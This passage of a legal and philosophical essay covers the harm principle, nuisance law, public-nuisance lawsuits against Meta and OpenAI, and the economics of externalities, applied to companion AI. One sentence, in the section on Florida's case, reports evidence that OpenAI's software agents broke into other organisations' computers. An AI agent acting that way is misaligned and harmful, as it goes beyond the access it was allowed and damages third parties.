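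According to Harcourt, people who wanted to restrict vice then began to justify restrictions by citing harm. Officials in New York and San Francisco moved against gay bathhouses because of AIDS. Mayor Rudolph Giuliani cracked down on begging and graffiti because he thought disorder led to murder and robbery. By the 1990s, both sides of the drug debate were arguing from harm. Reformers pointed to the damage done by the war on drugs, and Barry McCaffrey, who directed American drug policy, replied that drugs caused 50,000 deaths a year and $110 billion in social costs.

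Liberals had used the harm principle to exclude some conduct from legal regulation altogether. Harcourt argues that if their opponents can find a non-trivial harm in practically every vice, the principle no longer excludes anything. It also doesn't help anyone compare the harms of drug use with the harms of drug enforcement.

Harcourt's examples show that campaigners claim harm more often, but not that these claims succeed. He had challenged one himself in earlier work, when he reanalysed a well-known study of disorder and crime and questioned whether it supported Giuliani's theory. Statistical evidence can count against the claim that begging causes robbery, but not against the claim that it is sinful. If both sides must claim harm, at least some of their claims can turn out to be false.

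He anticipates this reply. He argues that careful fact-checking won't rescue the principle, because its limits always came from other values rather than from the idea of harm: self-development in Mill, the horror of human suffering in Hart, and equal respect for persons in Feinberg. When liberals of the 1960s went back to Mill's one famous sentence, they left those values out, so anyone could supply their own. *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* (2004) similarly calls the principle an empty vessel into which advocates can pour what they like.

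Harcourt is right about the one-sentence version. Feinberg agrees that his own version has lost "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality", but it still excludes some effects. Applied to Chicago, it would count a drunken assault outside a bar as a harm, but not a fall in house prices by itself, unless homeowners have a right that their neighbours keep prices up. Edwards points out in *Harm Principles* that there are many harm principles, and that many objections to "the" harm principle apply to only some of them.

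The rest of Harcourt's argument holds. Two people can accept Feinberg's definition, agree on every fact about a bar and still disagree about whether to close it. No version of the harm principle was meant to settle such disagreements, since its defenders always treated harm as necessary but not sufficient for coercion. Harcourt doesn't regret the end of the old debate, and he thinks that attention to harm on both sides, including the harm that punishment does, could lead to narrower remedies than outright bans.

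### An undetected nap

While you are at work, a stranger lets himself into your house without damaging the lock, spreads his own clean sheets over your bed, takes a nap, and leaves everything as he found it. You never find out and you lose nothing, but you would still be right to object.

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein uses this example in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) to argue that liberals should give up the harm principle. He says most liberals think the law may forbid the nap, but harm can't explain why. He proposes a "sovereignty principle" based on Mill's remark that each individual is sovereign over his body and mind. Under this principle, people are entitled to decide how to use their bodies and property. The state may restrict someone's conduct only to stop them from interfering with other people's independence, by using what belongs to others without permission or by damaging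 it.

The sovereignty principle covers the nap, and also a doctor groping an unconscious patient who never learns of it. Secretly recording someone, or building a chatbot that imitates them, might be the same type of wrong. The principle excludes the shopkeeper's lost customers, the rejected suitor and the sleepless neighbour, because nobody has taken from them anything that was theirs to control. The neighbour's suffering, however great, is never weighed as a reason to restrain the couple, which makes Ripstein's principle much harder to stretch than the one Harcourt criticised.

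A defender of Feinberg can say that you have an interest in controlling who enters your home, and that the nap sets this interest back. This reply keeps Feinberg's definition, but if every right brings with it an interest in nobody violating that right, then every wrong is automatically a setback, and rights alone determine what counts as a harm. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) reports the critics' conclusion that appeals to harm become superfluous once a principle of sovereignty is in place.

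Ripstein's principle has trouble with other cases too. A baby or a severely brain-damaged adult has no plans for anyone to interfere with, but can still be in pain. A passer-by who leaves a child to drown doesn't use or damage anything of the child's. The commuter in the smog interferes with nobody in particular, so a defender of the principle would have to explain how millions of innocent car journeys together violate someone's independence. Feinberg deals with the last two cases more easily.

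### Harm as a loss of autonomy

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, also puts freedom at the centre, but he means more by it than Ripstein does. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he says that we harm people when we worsen their prospects or limit the possibilities open to them. Raz cares about autonomy, which requires an adequate range of worthwhile options, the mental abilities to choose among them and enough independence from other people's control. A woman whose husband forbids her to work or see her friends has lost a great deal on this account, even if he never hits her and she never runs out of money.

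Raz also holds that people can harm someone without making them worse off than before. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, quotes his argument that one harms another "by denying him what is due to him", which compares the person's situation with how well off they should be. Raz thinks governments owe their citizens an adequate range of options. On his view, a government that provides no schools therefore harms the children who needed them, and it may tax people to pay for schools without violating the harm principle. Feinberg's and Ripstein's accounts support public spending less directly, because Feinberg would require a violation of someone's rights by an identifiable act or omission, and Ripstein would look for an interference with what already belongs to the child.

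Unlike Feinberg, Raz also allows the state to protect people from harming themselves in some cases. He says governments may encourage good ways of life and discourage bad ones, but he opposes using coercion to stop conduct that is merely immoral, because coercion itself violates autonomy. It puts one person under another's domination, and prison takes away nearly all of a prisoner's options, good and bad.

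The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that much coercion is milder than that. It gives the example of Jermaine Pennant, an English footballer convicted of drunk driving, who went on playing in the top division with an electronic tag under his sock. He still had worthwhile options. If a fine or a tag leaves someone's autonomy mostly intact, Raz needs another reason why the state may not use such penalties against harmless immorality. He could argue instead that coercion is disrespectful, but the philosopher Gerald Dworkin replies that a penalty may express disrespect only for what a person did.

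Pain is a further problem, because slapping a stranger hurts him but usually doesn't reduce his prospects. Feinberg gives a harder example, in which a man who loves to watch living things suffer spends every evening torturing his own animals to death on a large ranch, where nobody can see or hear. Animals have no autonomy in Raz's sense, so it is difficult to say on his definition that the man harms them. Feinberg solves the case by recognising only one interest in animals, freedom from cruel or wanton pain, and counting only violations of it as harm to them. He has to limit their interests in this way because we also put animals to work and slaughter them.

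### Culture as a kind of pollution

The Canadian philosopher Andrew Kernohan combined Feinberg's account of accumulative harm with a concern for people's ability to live well. In *Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression* (1998), he argued that a culture can harm people the way smog does. One joke about women's stupidity does no noticeable damage, but a girl who grows up among thousands of such jokes, films and casual assumptions may come to believe that she matters less than her brothers. Kernohan thinks people have a fundamental interest in finding out what is worth doing with their lives, and a false belief about her worth sets that interest back. He concluded that because liberals are committed to the equal worth of persons, a liberal state must actively help reform the culture.

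Kernohan's account would count harms that the other accounts mostly leave out. Ripstein's principle seems to exclude them, because nobody who tells a joke takes control of the girl's body or property. Raz could recognise her loss, since a girl who thinks she is unfit to be an engineer has fewer real options, but he would want the state to respond without coercion wherever the individual jokes are harmless. Feinberg's account is the closest to Kernohan's, and whether it covers these harms depends on whether they are enough like pollution.

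The analogy with pollution holds for the basic structure, in which many small contributions produce a large effect. It is weaker for the two features that made pollution manageable. Nobody can measure a culture's effect on a girl's beliefs as a doctor measures lung damage, and nobody can allot fair shares of permitted sexism, which would in any case mean the state rationing opinions. Kernohan's argument is therefore a much stronger case for schools, public campaigns and funding for neglected artists than for penalties on people who tell sexist jokes.

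Kernohan's argument also looks uncomfortably like Devlin's. Both hold that acts that seem harmless individually can together damage something everybody depends on. Kernohan can at least say who suffers and how, whereas Devlin spoke vaguely of society disintegrating. But Kernohan must still provide the same kind of evidence that Hart demanded of Devlin, and so must anyone who argues that millions of private conversations with companion AI will gradually make people worse at living with each other.

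## When does nuisance law stop what people do on their own property?

Judges were deciding which effects on neighbours justify interference long before Mill wrote *On Liberty*. In William Aldred's Case (1610), an English court held that Aldred could sue a neighbour whose pigsty fouled the air of his house. The judges added that he could not have sued a neighbour who merely spoiled his view. Both neighbours would have been acting on their own land and would have left Aldred worse off, so the court needed a further test to distinguish them.

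Nuisance law grew out of such cases. A private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with another person's use or enjoyment of land. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public, such as the right to travel along a road. American states now bring public nuisance claims against technology companies, including OpenAI, but private nuisance has more detailed rules about what people may do at home.

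### What a neighbour has to prove

A claimant first needs an interest in the affected land. In Hunter v Canary Wharf (1997), hundreds of Londoners complained that a new skyscraper had interfered with their television reception. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that only someone with a right to exclusive possession of a home, usually its owner or tenant, could sue. This excluded the owner's children and lodgers, even though their reception was affected too. The judges treated nuisance as a wrong against land, so compensation reflects how much less pleasant the home is to live in rather than how much each resident suffers. American courts usually let family members who live in the home sue as well.

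The interference must also be substantial by the standards of ordinary people. In Rogers v Elliott (1888), a Massachusetts man recovering from sunstroke went into convulsions when the bell of a nearby church rang. The priest knew this and refused to stop. The man lost his case because the bell would not have seriously disturbed an ordinary neighbour. A year later, in Robinson v Kilvert, an English court rejected the claim of a merchant whose unusually delicate brown paper had dried out in the warmth from the cellar below.

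The result in Rogers looks harsh, since the priest could easily have spared a man real suffering. The usual justification is that otherwise the most fragile person on a street would set the limits for everybody else. But the man's convulsions plainly set back his interests, and the priest's indifference looks like a wrong, so Feinberg could well count this as harm even though nuisance law gives no remedy for it.

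Finally, the interference must be unreasonable, and American and English courts test this differently. Many American courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. Under its 1979 volume on nuisance, an intentional interference is unreasonable if the gravity of the harm outweighs the utility of the conduct. An interference counts as intentional even if the person merely knows that it is bound to happen.

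Courts judge the gravity of the harm by its extent and kind, the social value of what the victim was doing, whether that activity suits the neighbourhood, and how easily the victim could have avoided the harm. They weigh this against the social value of the conduct that caused the harm, its fit with the neighbourhood, and whether the person responsible could practicably have prevented the harm. Even useful conduct is unreasonable if it causes serious harm and the person responsible could afford to compensate everyone affected and carry on.

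English judges do not weigh social value in this way when deciding whether there is a nuisance. They ask whether the defendant is making a common and ordinary use of the land, with proper consideration for the neighbours. What counts as ordinary depends on the locality. In Sturges v Bridgman (1879), a judge said that something could be a nuisance in Belgrave Square, a grand London address, without being one in Bermondsey, where tanners worked.

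Nuisance law gives people a great deal of protection when they use their homes in ordinary ways. In Southwark v Mills (1999), council tenants in London had so little soundproofing that they could hear their neighbours' televisions, quarrels and lovemaking. They sued the council and lost, because the neighbours were using their flats normally. Someone talking to a companion AI in the next flat would be in the same position as those neighbours, unless he made excessive noise.

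Motive can determine whether an activity is a nuisance. In Christie v Davey (1893), a man who disliked the music lessons next door banged on trays and whistled to spoil them, and the judge ordered him to stop. Both households were making noise, but the lessons were not a nuisance because only the man was acting out of spite.

### Being watched at home

In Fearn v Tate Gallery (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered a nuisance claim in which nothing physical crossed the boundary. The Tate Modern art museum in London opened a viewing gallery near the top of a new tower in 2016. One side faced a block of flats with floor-to-ceiling glass walls, a little over 30 metres away. Hundreds of thousands of people visited the gallery each year, and some looked into the living rooms, took photographs and posted them online.

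The trial judge accepted that intrusive viewing could be a nuisance but ruled against the flat owners, reasoning that the museum was using its building reasonably and that people who buy glass-walled flats can lower their blinds. The Court of Appeal also ruled against them, holding that overlooking someone's home can never be a nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and found for the owners by three votes to two.

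Lord Leggatt, who wrote for the majority, compared the owners' situation to "being on display in a zoo". He thought inviting the public to look out from a viewing platform was not an ordinary use of land, even in a busy part of London, so the owners did not have to put up with it or keep their blinds closed. The gallery's value to the public mattered only to the choice of remedy, which the court sent back to a lower court. The two dissenting judges would have asked more broadly what was reasonable between the neighbours and considered how easily the owners could protect themselves.

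The decision depended on constant observation by a crowd that the museum had invited. It does not give people a general right not to be overlooked. Someone who can see into the flat opposite from his own kitchen is using his kitchen normally.

Fearn establishes that a purely intangible intrusion can be a nuisance, which matters for AI because a conversation sends nothing tangible onto neighbouring land. But the intrusion in Fearn came from outside the home, so the case would help a person whose neighbours spy on her chats with a companion AI more than it would help neighbours who object to the chats.

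The Supreme Court's decision in Fearn could also help people recorded by a neighbour's device. In Fairhurst v Woodard (2021), a woman sued her neighbour in an English county court over his doorbell and security cameras, some of which could pick up her conversations. She won under harassment and data protection law, but her nuisance claim about privacy failed because the judge had to follow the Court of Appeal's ruling in Fearn, which the Supreme Court has since overturned. A householder constantly recorded by a neighbour's smart speaker might therefore have a nuisance claim today, if a court thought the recording was substantial and out of the ordinary. A visiting cousin recorded by a talking toy would have no such claim, because visitors have no interest in the land.

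### Knowing what goes on next door

Some neighbours object to conduct because they think it is immoral. The law professor John Copeland Nagle called these disputes "moral nuisances" in a 2001 article of that name. In such disputes, courts must decide whether the law protects the sleepless neighbour, whose distress Feinberg would not count as a reason for coercion.

Thompson-Schwab v Costaki (1956) is the leading English case. Residents of a respectable street in Mayfair, central London, complained that women were using a neighbouring house for prostitution. The defendants argued that a nuisance had to involve something physical, such as noise or a smell. The Court of Appeal rejected this and upheld a temporary injunction, an order to stop until trial. But the judges relied on what the residents could see. The women brought men back from the surrounding streets, and the residents had to watch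 them come and go.

The residents in Thompson-Schwab objected to what the visits were for. Seeing the visitors cannot explain the result by itself, because a dentist's patients are just as visible. The residents' moral reaction was therefore part of the interference, which makes the case look more like one about offence than about harm. It meets one part of Feinberg's test for offence, since people cannot easily avoid seeing what happens outside their own front door.

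Laws v Florinplace (1981) went further. Residents of another London street objected to a sex shop. The judge thought it arguable that a business could be such an affront to its neighbours that simply knowing it was there would make it a nuisance, even if they could see nothing indecent. However, the residents were asking for a temporary injunction, so he had to decide only whether they had a serious case to argue. The shop was also open to the public and advertised what it sold.

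American courts have often kept funeral homes out of residential streets, reasoning that a constant reminder of death depresses the people who live there. They have been less receptive to neighbours' fears about what might happen. In Nicholson v Connecticut Half-Way House (1966), Connecticut's highest court refused to stop a home for parolees from opening, because the neighbours' fear of crime was speculative. In Adkins v Thomas Solvent (1992), Michigan's highest court held that owners could not recover for a fall in house prices caused by fear of pollution that had never reached their land.

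The cases that neighbours won involved a visible business with customers at the door. None of them supports an injunction against what a couple does behind drawn curtains, and a person's romance with a chatbot is even harder for neighbours to notice. A neighbour who learned of the romance through gossip would have to rely on the broadest reading of Laws, a temporary ruling about a shop.

### Stopping the conduct or paying for it

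A court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to stop the activity or pay damages. In Boomer v Atlantic Cement (1970), people living near a cement plant outside Albany, New York, sued over its dirt, smoke and vibration. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The trial court put the permanent damage to the claimants' property at $185,000.

Under New York's existing rule, courts granted an injunction against a substantial nuisance even if stopping it would cost far more than the damage it caused. The state's highest court still granted an injunction, but agreed to lift it once the company paid the neighbours permanent damages for the lost value of their land. The dust continued. Judge Jasen dissented, objecting that the court was licensing a continuing wrong and that a company that had paid once would have no further reason to reduce its pollution.

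Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave this choice its standard analysis two years later, in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). They separate who has an entitlement from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without permission but must pay a price that a court sets. Some entitlements are inalienable, meaning the holder may not sell them. For example, people may not sell themselves into slavery.

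Combining the first two kinds of protection with the two possible holders gives four outcomes in a dispute over pollution:

| Holder of the entitlement | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours | The plant must close unless it buys every neighbour's consent | The plant may run if it pays damages that a court sets, as in Boomer |
| The plant | The plant may run unless the neighbours pay it whatever it asks to stop | The neighbours may close the plant if they pay compensation that a court sets |

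Arizona's highest court independently reached the last outcome in Spur Industries v Del E. Webb (1972). A developer had built a retirement community close to a cattle feedlot, and the smell and flies made homes there hard to live in or sell. The court ordered the feedlot's operator to move and the developer to pay for the move.

Calabresi and Melamed favour liability rules where bargaining would break down. If a plant needs the consent of a hundred households, each can demand most of what the plant would lose by closing. Where only two parties are involved and can easily talk, a property rule lets them set their own price. The economist Ronald Coase had already shown why the ease of bargaining matters.

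The distinction is also useful beyond land. Suppose a man wants a companion AI to imitate his former girlfriend. Under a property rule, the provider would need her permission, and she could refuse whatever it offered. Under a liability rule, the provider could proceed without her permission but would have to compensate her. The property rule seems better here, and Calabresi and Melamed's reasoning supports it, because there is one identifiable person to ask and a court would have little idea how much compensation to set.

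Damages are harder to calculate for a neglected partner. A court can measure what dust takes off a house's value by comparing its price with and without the dust, but a husband's attention has no market price. An injunction would be worse, since a judge would have to order him to spend his evenings differently.

### When the victim is the public

Public nuisance began as a crime against the Crown, for acts such as blocking a highway, and officials can still sue to stop a public nuisance without owning any affected land. A private individual can usually sue only after suffering a different kind of injury from the one the general public suffers. For example, someone who falls into an unlawful trench across a road can sue, but a commuter who has to drive around it can't.

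A public nuisance interferes with a right that belongs to the public as a whole, not just with many people's private rights. In the Restatement (Second)'s example, polluting a stream is a public nuisance if it closes a public beach or kills fish that everybody was entitled to catch, but not merely because it stops a hundred landowners from using the water on their own land. Claimants must also show that the defendant caused the interference, and many courts require that the defendant controlled whatever was causing it.

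These requirements became controversial when governments sued manufacturers. In State v Johnson & Johnson (2021), Oklahoma argued that the drug company's misleading marketing of opioid painkillers helped cause an epidemic of addiction. The trial judge ordered the company to pay $465 million for a year of treatment and prevention. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed the order five to one.

The majority thought the state was complaining about injuries to many individual patients, which did not add up to the violation of a public right. They also said the company no longer controlled its pills once it had sold them. Wholesalers, doctors, pharmacists and patients all made decisions after the sale, and the company's own drugs were about 3% of the opioids prescribed to Oklahomans. The judges also worried that the state's theory would have no limit, so that makers of alcohol or cars might have to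 pay for every social problem connected with their products.

Courts split over lead paint in the same way. Rhode Island's highest court threw out a verdict against paint makers in 2008 because the makers no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children and because each child's injury was private. A California appeals court held in 2017 that companies could be liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The American Law Institute sided with the courts that rejected such claims in 2020, when a volume of its third Restatement excluded harm caused by products from nuisance law.

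The sceptics have a good point about public rights. If any injury to enough people counts as an injury to "public health", the word "public" adds nothing, and the Restatement's hundred landowners should have won. The sceptics' point about control is also sound for pills and paint, but whether it applies to other products depends on how they work.

### Schools and states against social media

School districts have sued social-media companies for public nuisance, citing their own costs as well as injuries to individual pupils. More than 1,600 American districts have sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, according to *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026). AEI's *Public school districts and social media addiction* quotes a summary of the districts' theory by Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge handling the federal cases. The districts say that the companies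 deliberately designed their platforms to foster compulsive use, that children's health suffered, and that the districts had to spend a great deal as a result.

A school district is a third party here because it neither uses nor provides Instagram, but pays for the counsellors. Causation is hard to establish because the damage reaches the district only through children who chose to use the apps, and their distress may have other causes.

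Breathitt County, a rural Kentucky school district with about 1,600 students, was the first whose claims were due for trial. The companies asked for judgment without a trial on its negligence and nuisance claims, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in early 2026 (*Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*). The order only allowed a jury to hear the claims, and none did, because Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled in May and Meta settled later (JURIST, *Meta settles first lawsuit over harm to children's mental health*, 2026).

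Boninger criticises Breathitt's settlement with Google, YouTube's owner, for entrenching Google products in the district's schools and releasing Google from responsibility for future harm. She warns that it could become a template for hundreds of other districts. If so, the companies might pay for past damage while the alleged cause continues, much as the dust did in Boomer. The other districts' cases continue, and the parties to the next test trial have been arguing over witnesses, according to Law360's *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight*.

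New Mexico got further with its public-nuisance claim against Meta. On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid resolved the claim by ordering the company to put $567 million into a programme for young people's mental health (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*). He compared Meta's platforms to factories and described the psychological harm to children as their pollution, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The order came on top of $375 million in penalties that a jury had imposed in March.

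Biedscheid also ordered changes to the platforms in New Mexico, including warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. He did not order changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. ABC News reports that he thought changing them would be unfair to Meta, since its competitors use the same features. *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), from the local outlet Piñon Post, adds that he saw possible conflicts with free speech and with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

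The comparison with factories is weaker than it looks because smoke reaches people who never bought anything from the factory, while most of the psychological harm in New Mexico fell on the children who used the apps. That harm is more like an injury to a customer than to a neighbour. The state can reply that children do not consent as adults do, and that schools and families bear some of the burden. This reply would be much weaker if the users were adults. Meta has said it will appeal, so higher courts may take Oklahoma's view.

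### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida has applied the same theory to a chatbot. On 1 June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. Nine of the ten counts concern matters such as deceptive marketing, negligence and defective design, but Count X of the *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges a public nuisance, which it defines as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health".

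Florida claims a public right to "public health, safety, and peace in communities throughout Florida". It says OpenAI violated that right because ChatGPT encourages self-harm, violence, eating disorders, addiction to AI and cognitive decline, especially among teenagers. Florida also alleges that the company's conduct subverts "public order, decency, or morals", a charge that fits Lord Devlin's defence of enforcing morality better than Mill's harm principle.

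Of the listed harms, only violence falls mainly on third parties. The others fall first on the user, though they may also affect families and public services. Florida's lawyers mention people "impacted or affected" by ChatGPT who do not use it, but do not separate them from users. The nuisance count therefore mixes preventing harm to others with protecting users from themselves. That may be acceptable in a case about children, but when the users are adults, a liberal would want an argument for protecting them from themselves, and mixing the two aims hides the need for one.

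Florida asks the court to declare that OpenAI's marketing, promotion, sale and distribution of ChatGPT in the state are a public nuisance. It also wants money to abate the nuisance and a permanent injunction against the unlawful practices. These remedies are aimed at OpenAI and would not penalise Floridians for talking to ChatGPT.

So far the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July, arguing that a count about children's data really arose under a federal privacy law (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). In September a federal judge sent it back for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

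On 28 September, Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to bar minors in the state from ChatGPT and stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safety guardrails, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*. The motion also targets ChatGPT's use of first-person language and the way it prolongs conversations. Some of Florida's evidence of harm to outsiders concerns OpenAI's software agents breaking into other organisations' computers, which has little to do with private conversation. As of early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling on the motion or the nuisance count.

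OpenAI has argued the merits in separate lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose gunman had used ChatGPT. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product. The first argument concerns causation and could also help against the nuisance count. The second may be awkward there because Oklahoma's court refused to extend public nuisance to products, and a company that denies selling a product is less able to rely on that refusal.

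OpenAI also has more control over its product than the drug and paint makers had over theirs. Johnson & Johnson couldn't change a pill in a patient's cupboard, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, sees what users type and can change the model's replies for everyone at once. In this respect, a chatbot provider is more like the cement plant's owner than a manufacturer. Florida has a weaker argument that OpenAI interfered with a public right, because a hundred thousand damaging conversations look like the Restatement's hundred landowners. Its argument would be stronger if it could show damage to something people share, such as safety in public places.

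Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and legislators ideas about which chatbot features they might ban. If the courts reject the nuisance count, the suit's influence on legislators may last longer than its influence on plaintiffs. Legislators can define a specific duty in advance, whereas a company accused of "annoyance to the community" has to guess what a judge will think reasonable.

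### What depends on land

English judges once tried to use private nuisance against harmful conversation. In Khorasandjian v Bush (1993), the Court of Appeal let a young woman sue in nuisance over a man's pestering telephone calls to her parents' house, although she had no legal interest in the property. The House of Lords disapproved of this in Hunter, where Lord Goff said that such calls are just as much an abuse if the woman receives them at work or at a friend's home. By then, Parliament had passed a law against harassment, which protects people wherever they are.

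The same objection applies to most spillovers from AI. A deceived partner, an imitated former lover or an attacked stranger suffers the same injury whether they own a house, rent a room or live abroad. Private nuisance would protect only those who happened to have rights in land. The locality test doesn't transfer either, because a chatbot behaves the same way in Belgrave Square as in Bermondsey.

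Tying nuisance to land also limits how many people can complain. A judge can find out who a cement plant's neighbours are and how much dust reaches each of them. Millions of people might say that other people's companion AI has made society colder, and a judge would have no test comparable to distance for separating those with a real grievance from those who dislike the practice.

Other parts of nuisance law make sense even when no land is involved. If courts judged an effect by how it would strike an ordinary person, the most easily upset outsider could not set the rules for everyone's chats. The protection for ordinary use would cover most of what adults do with a companion AI, including things their partners find hurtful, but the rule about spite would still allow action against someone who uses a chatbot to torment an ex. The choice between stopping conduct and charging for it arises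 wherever an activity is valuable to some people and harmful to others. The judges in Boomer could make that choice because they could compare a figure for the damage, $185,000, with the value of the plant.

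## When does economics treat a spillover as a reason to intervene?

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and isn't reflected in the price. The dust in Boomer was one. Cement buyers paid for limestone, fuel and wages, but nobody paid for the dirt on the neighbours' houses until a court made the company do so. Economists ask whether some change would bring gains larger than the losses it causes. They don't ask whether the dust wronged anybody, as Feinberg would before calling it a harm.

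### Pigou's remedy

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou considers cases in which one person's paid service to another incidentally helps or hurts people outside the deal. For example, a lamp at the door of a private house also lights the street. A landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the farm next door. The alcohol trade leaves the public to pay for extra police and prisons.

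Pigou's "crowning illustration" is a case of harm within the family. Women who worked in factories just before or after giving birth earned wages, but he thought the work often gravely injured their children's health. He knew that infant deaths were not clearly higher where more mothers worked. He explained that families in which the mother refused factory work might be even poorer, which could hurt the children more than the work did. He concluded that a ban should come with relief for the families it impoverished. Anyone who wants to ban companion AI for the sake of users' families should likewise ask what the users would do instead.

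Pigou's remedy depends on marginal costs. The marginal private cost of an activity is what one more unit costs the people who choose it. The marginal social cost adds what that unit costs everybody else. Suppose a man has a flat-rate subscription to a companion AI, so another hour costs him nothing. The first hour of an evening is worth $6 to him, the second $3 and the third $1, and each hour costs his wife $2 in lost company. He will use it for all three hours, although the third costs her more than it is worth to him. A tax of $2 an hour, equal to the cost he imposes on her, would make him stop after two.

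The tax would not prevent the first two hours, because they are worth $9 to him and cost her only $4. Pigou wants to reduce a harmful activity only to the point where a further cut would cost more than it saves, which usually leaves some of the activity in place. He would also tax alcohol to charge drinkers for the police and prisons that drinking makes necessary, whereas Mill's reason for taxing it was to raise revenue.

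### One user and one partner

In a hypothetical example, a companion service is worth $20 a month to its user, beyond what he pays for it, and costs his partner $25 in lost time and attention. The provider could change the design, for instance by stopping the evening messages that prompt him to return. The change would cost the user $5 and spare the partner $20. The provider breaks even either way.

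| Rule | User | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | +$20 | −$25 | −$5 |
| Ban | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Design change | +$15 | −$5 | +$10 |

The design change does better than either option in the first two rows because it removes most of the harm and keeps most of the benefit. A legislator who compared only those two rows would choose the ban.

The partner would still prefer the ban, which leaves her with no loss. But economists usually favour the design change, because the user could pay her $5 to make up her loss and still be $10 ahead. They often don't require him to pay. Dollars are also an imperfect measure of loss, since what people would pay to avoid something depends on how much money they have. A partner with no income of her own may be miserable but unable to offer $25.

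### Who should give way?

Pigou would start from the partner's $25 loss and ask how to restrain the user. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that harm of this kind is reciprocal, because protecting one person hurts the other. A ban spares the partner that loss but costs the user $20. Coase wrote that "the problem is to avoid the more serious harm", which may mean that the victim should adjust. In Sturges v Bridgman, for example, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor only after the doctor built a consulting room next to it. Moving the consulting room might have cost less than stopping the machinery.

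His second point is that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will find the best arrangement themselves, whichever of them has the legal right. Suppose the user is free to do as he likes, and he and his partner can get the provider to make the change. She would pay up to $20 for it and he would accept anything over $5, so they can agree on $10. Now suppose she has a legal right to veto his use. He would pay up to $15 to keep the redesigned service and she would accept anything over $5, so they can again agree on $10. In both cases the service is redesigned and their combined net benefit is $10 a month.

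The law still greatly affects how well off each of them is. Compared with having no service at all, the partner ends up $15 worse off if the user has the right and $5 better off if she has it herself. Coase's argument shows that both rules can be efficient, but not which is fair. It also works best where people reasonably disagree about who should have the right. Nobody thinks a householder should have to negotiate with a burglar to keep her silver, even if the burglar would value it more.

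In *Externality*, Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962) asked which externalities are worth correcting. They call an externality "Pareto-relevant" if the person affected could pay the other to change his behavior and both would be better off. In the example, the partner's loss is Pareto-relevant at first because a change that costs the user $5 saves her $20. The $5 a month she still loses after the change is not Pareto-relevant, because she would pay at most $5 to end it and the user would want at least $15 to give up the service.

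An efficient arrangement can leave someone worse off than if the activity didn't exist. Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that an externality alone doesn't justify intervening. The economics blog Knowledge Problem, which quotes their paper at length, gives the example of a gardener whose neighbours enjoy her flowers. If she has already planted so many that another $20 from a neighbour wouldn't persuade her to plant more, paying her would transfer money without producing more flowers.

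The cost of intervening also matters. The design change is worth $15 a month more than having no rule, so a law that cost more than $15 a month per couple to administer would do more harm than good.

### Why a couple might bargain when strangers cannot

In *The Firm, the Market and the Law*, Coase (1988) complained that economists had ignored the costs of making a deal. The parties have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. People often overlook this and read Coase as saying that markets solve externalities without government.

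A couple know each other, can talk every day and can often tell when one of them breaks a promise. They can also bargain without cash. For example, he might give up his AI companion on weekday evenings if she gives up something that annoys him. Economic models of marriage often assume this kind of bargaining. *Can looser ties sustain marriage?* (2026) presents a model of marriage and divorce in which a couple stay together if some transfer between them leaves both better off than apart.

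People can't bargain over AI use they don't know about. Secret use was common in the Wheatley Institute's survey of young adults. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit community, only 0.7% of posts described a companion kept secret from a human partner, while 4.1% described open use. The survey is probably more reliable on this point, since people with a secret have a reason not to post about it. Even when the use is open, a wife who can't afford to leave her husband has little bargaining power, and children in the home have even less.

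Couples also can't bargain over design on their own. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) points out that a commercial AI companion brings its provider into the relationship. A husband and wife can agree that he will use the companion two evenings a week, but they can't make the provider change how it responds when he tries to log off. If the provider offers only the original service, their best deal is for him to stop, and they lose the $10 that the redesigned version would have given them. A rule requiring providers to offer a less demanding setting would let couples choose it without imposing it on users who live alone.

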